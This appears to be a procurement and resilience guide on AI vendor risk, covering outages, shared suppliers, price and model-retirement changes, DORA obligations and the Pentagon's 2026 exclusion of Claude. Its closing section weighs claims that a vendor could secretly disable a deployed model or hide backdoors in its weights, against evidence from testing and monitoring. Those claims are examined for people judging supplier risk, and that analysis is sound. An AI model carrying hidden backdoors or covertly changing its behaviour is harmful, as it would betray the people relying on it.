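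This is decent evidence that a large buyer can find competent European suppliers of ordinary cloud services, but weaker evidence on the rest of the objection. The Commission was judging its own programme, and its security ratings reflect how many certificates a supplier holds, which is only a rough guide to how the supplier would cope with a skilled attacker. Its announcement includes no price comparison with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the tender doesn't settle whether sovereignty costs more. The announcement also doesn't compare the AI models on offer with the leading American ones, and a buyer could get an excellent European cloud but still have to accept a weaker model.

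The Proximus group falls between the two positions. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, the joint venture that supplies the group's Google-based services. Customers get much of Google's technology, while European staff run it and hold the data. If the US government banned further exports to S3NS, the service should keep running, but it would become less secure with each month without patches. It may still last long enough for a ministry that needs six months to move elsewhere.

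Buyers can limit the cost by applying strict rules only where a cut-off or disclosure would do serious harm. An institution can use the framework's results to decide which systems may run on which supplier. For example, it can accept more foreign control over a public website about holiday dates than over police records.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set binding rules for public buyers. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) forecasts final adoption in late 2027 and describes the Act's own four levels, which range from keeping data in the EU at level 1 to full supply-chain transparency without foreign interference at level 4. A contract that requires only level 1 would therefore leave the buyer almost as exposed to a shutdown as before.

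Most of those who call the proposal discriminatory come from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Irion and Zuzanna Warso make the opposite criticism in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), that the proposal is likely to preserve the status quo. One reason is that it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information security issue. Information security rules are better suited to the risk of a leak than to the risk of a shutdown.

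The proposal concerns public buyers, but Corrib Bank would do well to borrow its idea of minimum levels and set separate ones for disclosure and loss of service. The bank's American model might meet the disclosure minimum for routine customer letters if staff leave out account numbers. To meet the minimum for loss of service, the bank would need a tested replacement that the US government could not cut off on the same day.

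## The ChatGPT outage of June 2025: losing a service without an attacker

Governments rarely cut off an AI vendor's customers, but AI services often fail by accident. On 10 June 2025, many users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, got error messages for much of the European working day because a routine software update had disconnected some of OpenAI's servers.

### What the update did

The trouble began at 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June, according to OpenAI's incident report. The company's models run on cloud servers with GPUs, the processors that do a model's calculations. An automatic daily update to the operating system restarted the program that manages a server's network connections. This program conflicted with another networking tool on the same servers. The conflict deleted the routes that tell a server where to send data, so the affected servers lost contact with the rest of the system.

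The remaining servers could not handle every request. The error rate stayed at about 5 per cent for the first two hours while capacity was rebalanced, then peaked at about 35 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for the API. The worst six hours ran from 2 am to 8 am in California, or 10 am to 4 pm in Dublin.

OpenAI's engineers received alerts at once, but they had no emergency tool for reconnecting servers that had lost their network connection. They had to reinstall the system on the affected machines, and automation to speed up the recovery was not ready until 6:49 am. The API recovered fully at 12:30 pm and ChatGPT at 3 pm, more than 15 hours after the update. OpenAI has since turned off automatic daily updates on these servers and said it was planning regular recovery drills.

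At the worst point, about three in four API requests still succeeded, so a backup set to take over only when the main service stops responding would have stayed idle all day. A buyer could instead switch to the backup when, say, more than 10% of requests fail over five minutes.

The outage had an ordinary type of cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in language-model services.

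### The longest outage of 2026 and current uptime

The longest complete outage reported at a major AI provider in 2026 appears to be DeepSeek's. Its chatbot was down for 7 hours 13 minutes on 30 March, according to Prothom Alo's *DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise in early 2025*, and the company gave no reason. OpenAI's June 2025 disruption lasted more than twice as long, but its service kept answering most requests.

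Partial failures lasted longer. Pingoru's *Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI) incident* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft notice that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model was degraded in seven regions of the Azure cloud for just over 20 hours on 9 and 10 March. In November, Anthropic (2026) logged a fault of more than 24 hours in the tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365, caused by a failure in Microsoft's service. A company that used Claude to search its email would have counted this as a day's outage, but one that used Claude to write code might not have noticed.

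Published uptime figures reduce all this to one number per service. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the figures below from the vendors' status pages on 4 September 2026. The last two columns convert them into hours.

| Service | Uptime over 90 days | Downtime in 90 days | Downtime in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours | 31.5 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
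| Claude website and apps | 99.4% | 13.0 hours | 52.6 hours |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours | 43.8 hours |

The vendors calculate these figures themselves and average them over many models and types of customer. The figures also change quickly. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91 per cent uptime for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026, so its downtime had quadrupled by the summer. Uptime can vary just as much between one vendor's products. In the 90 days to 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported 100 per cent for its government service and 99.36 per cent for its website.

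User complaints suggest that reliability has worsened. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites data from the measurement company Ookla, which counted days when a service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four AI apps, Ookla counted six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may reflect growth in the number of users.

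### When separate suppliers fail together

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted the AI search engine Perplexity, the messaging app Signal and the British bank Lloyds. All three depended on AWS data centres in northern Virginia, either directly or through other services, but a supplier register would have listed them as unrelated companies.

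According to Amazon, two automated programs maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program was running late and replaced the current addresses with an old set. The other then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address, so other programs could not find it. Amazon corrected this within three hours, but by then the fault had disrupted the system that starts new virtual servers, and full recovery took until the afternoon in California.

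A month later a different kind of shared supplier failed. OpenAI (2025) reports that its websites returned errors for about three hours on 18 November because an outside networking company had released a faulty configuration. The API and mobile apps kept working, so a customer could have kept using OpenAI through those.

Other overlapping outages are harder to interpret. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the outage. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok was down for 3 hours 37 minutes.

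Anthropic could be one of those partners. It rents Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. However, Constantin adds that SpaceX rented out the data centre because it had trouble making the site work for Grok, so Grok and Claude may not share the same machines. Others blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Azure's incident history. A common cause for Claude and Grok is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI's problem started more than an hour after Claude's main outage.

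A buyer can look for shared suppliers before an outage. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a searchable public map of who supplies, funds and owns whom in the AI industry, covering about 9,700 organisations. They started with 36 model developers, ran automated web searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The map can show that two vendors rent from the same cloud company, but it can't prove that they are independent, because public documents leave out private deals. Because it maps companies, it may also not show whether two vendors use the same building.

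Buyers' own disclosures are less detailed. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. The reports mostly name a few large AI vendors, led by Microsoft. In 2025, 12.2 per cent of reports mentioned AI risks from suppliers. Only 4.3 per cent discussed any AI risk in terms Jaworski and Sutton counted as substantive, with a specific mechanism and concrete controls. The classifier made mistakes, particularly in identifying vendors, so the trends are more reliable than the exact figures.

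### What a second supplier is worth

A service that is available 99.5 per cent of the time, as the Claude API was that summer, is down for 43.8 hours a year. If a buyer adds a second supplier with the same record and the two fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each supplier's downtime has a shared cause, such as a cloud region that both rent. If *d* is each supplier's total downtime and *s* the shared part, both as a fraction of the year, then approximately:

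Time when both are down = s + (d − s)²

With *d* at 0.005 and *s* at 0.001, this gives 0.001016 of the year, or about 8.9 hours. The shared cause accounts for a fifth of each supplier's downtime, but it makes the time without either service about 40 times longer than if their outages were independent. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same cause would shorten this time by only about eight minutes a year. Replacing one of the first two with a supplier that uses different infrastructure would shorten it far more.

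These figures assume the backup takes over instantly. If the main service fails 30 times a year and staff need ten minutes to switch each time, they lose five hours a year even with perfectly independent suppliers.

### Preparing to switch models

A replacement model won't behave like the original, because its developer trained it on different text and rewarded different answers. Corrib Bank may have spent months adjusting the instructions that make its American model write polite, accurate replies to customers. Given the same instructions, another model might leave out the paragraph on how to complain, or refuse to discuss a customer's debts. A small change in format can also break a program that reads the output.

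The bank therefore needs to choose a second model and test it on its own letters before an outage. The sample should be fairly large. If the second model makes a serious mistake in 4 per cent of letters, a test of 20 letters has a 44 per cent chance of finding none, while a test of 200 should find about eight. The bank should keep the letters, approved replies, prompts and scoring rules outside the main supplier's system, since an outage could lock it out of them. It also has to repeat the test whenever either model changes.

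Software can switch to a backup, but it may lose the conversation. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 mid-conversation failures. When their software sent the whole conversation to the backup, the backup retained an earlier fact 99.2 per cent of the time. When only the last message was sent, the figure was close to zero. Pandey and Singh work for a company that runs software of this kind, and the last-message version was bound to fail because it discarded the history. Many programs already send the whole conversation with every request, so the buyers at risk are those who rely on the supplier to store it.

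A second result from the same tests is probably more useful. When 100 conversations switched at once and kept retrying at fixed intervals, they exceeded the backup's usage limit and were locked out. Waiting longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation, solved this. Real outages could make the problem worse, because one supplier's customers may all turn to the same alternative. On 3 September 2026, Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services without an official outage notice, which made it the obvious alternative for customers of the other three.

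During an outage, staff should take over some of the work. If a Corrib clerk answers 12 letters an hour with the model and five without it, each hour of outage leaves seven letters per clerk unanswered. The bank can identify in advance which letters have legal deadlines and which can wait until the next day, and it should keep templates that staff can fill in by hand. It could also test the Chinese open-weight model on its Galway servers as a second backup. That model would probably write worse letters than the American one, but it doesn't depend on an outside AI service.

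The bank could test these preparations by blocking its main model for an afternoon, timing the switch, and checking that the backup account has working passwords, a high enough usage limit and permission to handle customer data. The same preparations help if a government orders a cut-off or the developer retires the model, although the bank then needs a replacement it can use for months.

### When the supplier closes for good

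Builder.ai, a London company that promised to build apps with AI, had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft. In May 2025 it announced it was entering insolvency proceedings. According to press reports, a lender had seized $37 million from its accounts, and it owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million, largely for cloud services. Customers whose apps ran in Builder.ai's cloud accounts relied on the company to pay for hosting, which it could no longer do.

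When a supplier shuts down for good, switching temporarily to a backup is not enough. The usual protection is escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy of the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. The deposit can also include documentation, installation instructions and, if the supplier owns its model, the weights. The deposit is of little use if the copy is two years old or nobody has tried to build a working product from it.

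Escrow doesn't retain the staff who understood the code, pay for servers or produce the next security patch. It also can't include anything the supplier had no right to hand over. Corrib Bank's Dublin start-up could deposit its own program but probably not the model it resells, so the bank would need its own contract with that model's developer. The bank should also export its alerts and past decisions regularly, because the latest copy may be all it has when the start-up closes.

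### What European law requires of financial firms

Corrib Bank has to do much of this by law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. The strictest rules cover services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, operations or legal compliance. Sorting money-laundering alerts probably counts as critical or important, but drafting routine letters may not.

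The bank must have a documented and tested exit plan for such a service. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data and the work to another supplier or in-house. It must cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in quality.

DORA requires a bank to assess concentration risk before it signs a contract. The bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important services. If the supplier can subcontract the work, the bank must also weigh the risks of long subcontracting chains. DORA sets no maximum share for any one supplier, so the bank can accept a concentration if it has properly assessed the risk.

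All technology contracts must state where the supplier processes data, what level of service it promises, how either side can end the contract, and how the customer gets its data back if the supplier becomes insolvent. Contracts for important functions must also include audit rights, precise performance targets and a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the customer leaves. The transition period is useful in a dispute with a financially healthy supplier, but it would have been much less useful with Builder.ai, which lacked the money to keep operating.

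DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies also develop their own AI models, but the list included no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or France's Mistral. The supervisors update the list every year, so a bank should check the latest version. A bank that buys Claude through AWS has a contract with a supervised company, but that gives it no assurance about Anthropic's own reliability.

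### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had technology failures within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) lists the failures and the causes that the organisations or officials gave.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email, Teams and Copilot | A defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
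| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network; flights grounded nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Systems that did not restart after security patching |

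The timing led many people to suspect something worse, and conspiracy theories spread on social media. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) also reports panic buying. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure.

These explanations come from the organisations themselves, and Microsoft had not said what its network fix was for. But the only evidence for a coordinated attack was the timing, which is weak evidence because failures are common. OpenAI alone logged 36 incidents in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck.

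There was also one real attack, in which an intruder breached an unclassified CIA system, according to a person who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The system handled publicly available information, and the person said no classified material was involved.

A manager who mistook the Microsoft outage for an attack might have changed every password and rushed to install security patches. New passwords would not have restored anyone's email, and the director of national intelligence blamed patching for the NSA's outage. A manager who instead froze all updates would have left open a serious flaw in the programming language Java, which US cyber authorities urged organisations to patch on 17 November. At the CIA, restarting the system or switching to a backup would not have shown what the intruder took or how they got in.

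A buyer can switch to a backup without knowing the cause of an outage. Corrib Bank's staff can start using the second model as soon as errors pass the agreed limit. Before the bank replaces its passwords, freezes updates or drops the supplier, it should ask the supplier for a written account of the cause and check its own logs for signs of an intruder.

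## Windsurf's loss of Claude: a supplier changes the terms

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude it had given Windsurf, a company that makes an AI code editor. The models were working normally, and Windsurf wanted to keep paying for them. This was different from an outage, when a vendor wants to restore service as much as its customers do.

### How Windsurf lost its supply

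Windsurf's editor lets programmers choose among models from several developers, and Claude was one of the models Windsurf recommended. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a reasoning version of 3.7.

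The press had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that these reports were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access. Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that computing capacity was limited and Anthropic wanted to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

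Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and in July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf. On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

In the meantime, people on free plans and trials lost direct access to the three older models. Windsurf warned of possible short-term capacity problems while it bought more Claude capacity from other companies that host the models. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users who still wanted Claude could open their own Anthropic account and enter its access key in the editor, which let them run Sonnet 4 inside Windsurf while Windsurf could not buy it from Anthropic.

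The American Bazaar reports that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Windsurf lost access without a security breach, a government order or a model failure, and the best warning was in the business press.

Cursor faced a similar cutoff a year later, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), which quotes Reuters. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, 2026), which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare. Cursor was also less exposed than most customers because it already offered Grok 4.5, a model built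 with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

### A new price for the same subscription

A vendor can change its terms without cutting a customer off. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave customers 35 days' notice that its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, would charge by usage from 1 June, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

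The monthly fees stayed the same, for example $19 per user for a business. Before June, the fee covered a number of "premium requests", and a quick question could cost as much as a coding task that ran for hours. From June, it covered credits of equal value, and each task used them up according to how many tokens it processed. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that runs Copilot, explained that it had been absorbing much of the cost of long tasks and could not continue.

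Customers also lost a fallback. Previously, they could continue with a cheaper model after running out of premium requests. Now a company that runs out has to buy more credits or, if it has capped its spending, go without the service until the next month's allowance.

Even people who had paid for a year in advance were only partly protected. They kept the old system until their plans expired, but from 1 June GitHub counted each use of some models as more requests. Business customers got $30 of credits a month for their $19 fee, but only from June to August. A manager who planned the year's work around that allowance would have had 37 per cent fewer credits in September.

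On 25 November 2026, OpenAI emailed subscribers to its coding tool, Codex, that some requests had been using up too little of their allowance. It had corrected the count, so they might reach their limits sooner at the same price. Unlike GitHub, which published its rates, OpenAI gave no figures in the email, according to *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026). A company therefore couldn't calculate how much less work its subscription would now buy.

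### The end of a model

Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and requests to the model began to fail 61 days later, on 30 November. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones and gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. For Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, that date is 9 June 2027. A buyer who adopts a model at launch can plan on about a year of use, but one who started with Sonnet 4.5 in August 2026 had it for four months at most. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends 12 to 18 months' warning, which is six to nine times Anthropic's minimum.

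Moving to the replacement can require code changes as well as new tests. Recent Claude models reject a setting called temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. A program that set a low temperature to get consistent answers from Sonnet 4.5 would get an error from Sonnet 5.5, the recommended successor.

The notice period can depend on which product the customer bought. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, from 29 January to 13 February, before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. API access was unaffected, and business customers could keep the model in their custom assistants for another seven weeks (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on its Bedrock service.

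### A rule about who owns the customer

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies controlled from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place (Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The word "includes" leaves room for other cases, so a company with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder could still count as controlled from China. The rule took effect immediately (The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*). An executive put the cost to Anthropic in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms*, 2025), which suggests that some large customers lost access.

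This looks like foreign-control risk because Anthropic's reasons concern the Chinese government's power. Anthropic cited a legal duty to help the state, the same kind of duty that worries DeepSeek's customers. It also feared that subsidiaries abroad would use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military or to train competing models.

However, Anthropic was worried about a government's power over its customers, not over a vendor. For example, neither China nor the United States had ordered Anthropic to drop a logistics company in Singapore with a majority owner in Shanghai. Such a company would have lost Claude because its vendor changed the terms of service, which is a procurement risk for the company.

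The difference affects what the Singapore company should do. Moving its data to another country would not help, since the rule applies wherever a customer operates. Switching to another American vendor might have helped. OpenAI's products were also unavailable within China (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025), but Anthropic was the first major American AI company to exclude customers by ownership. A European manufacturer about to sell a majority stake to a Chinese investor should check its AI vendors' ownership rules before it signs.

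### Clauses that answer these changes

*AI Vendor Risk*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, recommends commitments on model versions and the return or deletion of data, along with duties that also bind the vendor's subcontractors. The cases above suggest how to word price and notice clauses. A price limit should fix what a unit buys as well as its price, since GitHub changed what a unit buys without changing the fee. A notice clause should cover cuts in capacity, since a vendor can leave a contract in place and supply very little under it.

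The table compares the main clauses with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses. The last column gives a rough estimate for a mid-sized company with no special bargaining power.

| Clause | What a customer would want | Anthropic's standard terms | Can an ordinary buyer get more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days before the vendor changes the terms or leaves | 30 days; none when the law changes or forbids the service | Sometimes, by buying a fixed term |
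| Price limit | No increase during the term, and a fixed definition of each unit | New published rates apply after 30 days, unless the parties agree otherwise | Often, in return for committed spending |
| Fixed version | A named version that stays available for an agreed time | A separate policy gives 60 days' notice of retirement | A named version, yes; a longer life, rarely |
| Limits on suspension | Emergencies only, with written reasons | Several grounds, including a material increase in cost | Rarely |
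| Help with transition | Continued service while the customer moves | Access ends when the contract does | Rarely, though financial firms have DORA behind them |
| Data return | A usable export, then deletion | The customer owns the outputs; Anthropic destroys confidential information on request | Usually, and the customer can keep its own copies |
| Pass-through | Prompt warning of changes by the vendor's own suppliers | Anthropic may suspend service if one of its suppliers cuts it off | From a small reseller, yes |

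The terms give a customer 60 days' warning that it will lose one model but only 30 that it will lose all of them.

Windsurf got less than a week, not those 30 days, but this doesn't show that Anthropic broke a contract. Windsurf's agreement isn't public, and cutting its capacity didn't necessarily end the agreement. The version of the standard terms that ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking site, captured in May 2026 is also dated 17 June 2025, about two weeks after the cut.

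### What an ordinary buyer can obtain

A small company that clicks "I agree" gets the vendor's standard terms. Even very large customers can't dictate every term, as the Pentagon found when it asked Anthropic for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Buyers should therefore concentrate on terms that vendors already offer.

A fixed term is probably the most useful of these. In an earlier version of its services agreement, OpenAI agreed to provide the service for the period on the customer's order form, with at least 30 days' notice if either side did not want to renew. This gives the buyer much more security than a monthly account, which the vendor can usually end at short notice. In exchange, the buyer must pay for the whole period, even if a better model comes out before it ends.

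Standard terms also include some rights to leave. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* lets a customer object to a new subcontractor that would handle the customer's data. If they can't settle the objection within 30 days, either side may end the affected service. OpenAI then refunds prepaid fees, but the customer has to find another supplier.

European buyers have some help from the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and probably covers many hosted AI services. It requires cloud providers to help departing customers switch, normally within 30 days. It was designed for customers who choose to leave, so it may do little for those whose vendor has dropped them.

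A buyer has more influence over a small supplier, and should use it to get warnings passed on. When Anthropic retired two older models, the automation company Make warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows relying on them would fail after that date. Corrib Bank could ask its Dublin start-up to forward any such notice within two working days, and to give 90 days' warning before changing models. But if the start-up's own supplier gives only 30 days' notice, the start-up can keep the 90-day promise only if it has another model ready.

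### Why vendors want a right to suspend

Misuse is the strongest case for letting a vendor suspend access without notice. If criminals steal a customer's access key and use it to write malware, the vendor has to stop them within minutes, and a 30-day notice period would let them continue. Suspension also protects the customer, who would otherwise pay for the stolen usage.

Scarce capacity is also a real problem, because a vendor with too few processors can't serve every customer in full, and a strict duty to one may slow service for the rest. Still, capacity problems usually build up over weeks, so a vendor could often reduce a customer's share in stages. This argument doesn't support Anthropic's right to suspend service because of a material increase in cost, since rising costs are an ordinary business risk and Anthropic can already raise its published prices with 30 days' notice.

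Competition is a fair reason to stop supplying a customer, but a weaker reason to do so within days. A vendor may reasonably refuse to supply a rival that could learn from its models' answers, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to keep Claude-generated data from OpenAI. But OpenAI also distrusted SpaceX and still gave Cursor 76 days. A sensible arrangement would let vendors suspend service immediately for attacks, serious misuse and legal bans, but require notice when the reason is commercial.

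### Why compensation is not enough

Suppose Corrib Bank pays Anthropic €5,000 a month under the standard terms and loses the service because Anthropic breaks the contract. The bank could recover at most the previous 12 months' fees, €60,000. It could not claim for lost business or the cost of a substitute. If Anthropic suspends the service as the contract allows, it owes no damages.

To enforce a claim, the two sides must first try to settle informally for up to 45 days and then go to arbitration, which for a European customer takes place in Dublin. The terms don't stop the bank from asking a court to order continued service, but Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice, so such an order would probably gain the bank only a few weeks. More generous damages wouldn't solve the problem either, because the bank's customers need their letters answered now.

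The bank needs an operational fallback when switching models takes longer than the notice period. If testing and installing a replacement takes 45 days, the 61 days' notice that Sonnet 4.5 customers had would be enough. Thirty days' notice of termination would leave 15 days uncovered, and an immediate suspension would leave all 45. For those days the bank needs the same backup model and manual procedures as in an outage.

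Windsurf kept operating because it already offered Gemini and could buy some Claude capacity elsewhere. Corrib Bank could similarly open an account with a second company that hosts its current Claude model. The bank could then keep using the model, with the same prompts, during a commercial dispute with its usual cloud company. But if Anthropic excluded the bank, the second host might have to refuse it too, so the bank would also need a model from another developer.

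## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude: the dispute and the security evidence

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that it would stop using Claude because Anthropic would not allow every lawful use of it. Here the customer dropped the vendor, the reverse of the Windsurf dispute. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model, but it instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws aimed at sabotage. A trial court set aside one of these designations in August, and an appeals court upheld the other in September.

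### From a $200 million agreement to a removal order

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

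The usage policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon granted the clearance.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

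Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans from large amounts of data. Better models might remove the first objection, which is mainly about the product's limits, but they could strengthen the second, which is mainly about what a government should do.

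Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. His threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

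Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban the government later conceded had no statutory basis.

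Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and it took effect immediately. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the determination later that day.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into contracts. Lin dates the order 5 March, while Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates it 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September. Parloff's live account of a 30 July hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), reports that a government lawyer said removal would finish by 30 September.

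### The memorandum's technical claims

Michael, who is also under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page risk memorandum behind the determination. It is dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's announcement, and Lin found no other analysis supporting the designation. Anthropic first saw the memorandum on 19 March, ten days after going to court.

The most serious claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. A shutdown would be a continuity failure that the vendor caused deliberately, and a secret alteration would be a technical compromise.

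Two Anthropic executives answered this claim in written declarations. They said that Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access it, see the prompts, change anything or shut it down. The deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon must approve before use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

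Anthropic has an interest in this account being believed, but the Pentagon and its contractors run these systems and could have contradicted it. The government produced no evidence against it.

The claim would have been much stronger if it had been about an ordinary hosted service. Some defence contractors may use the standard Claude through Anthropic's API, and the evidence about classified systems does not cover them.

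Michael also described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. This is a claim of technical compromise. The evidence on access gives good reason to doubt one kind of backdoor, a hidden way into a running model, but it doesn't address the other kind, behaviour hidden in the weights.

The testing is the relevant evidence on hidden behaviour. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon also said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim to have found any.

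In the third technical claim, about drift, Michael wrote that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. This would be a continuity risk unless someone degraded the model deliberately. A static copy takes in no new training data from its developer. Its knowledge of a foreign army's equipment, for example, will go out of date, but the Pentagon can anticipate this and decide when to replace the model.

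### The memorandum's claims about Anthropic's conduct

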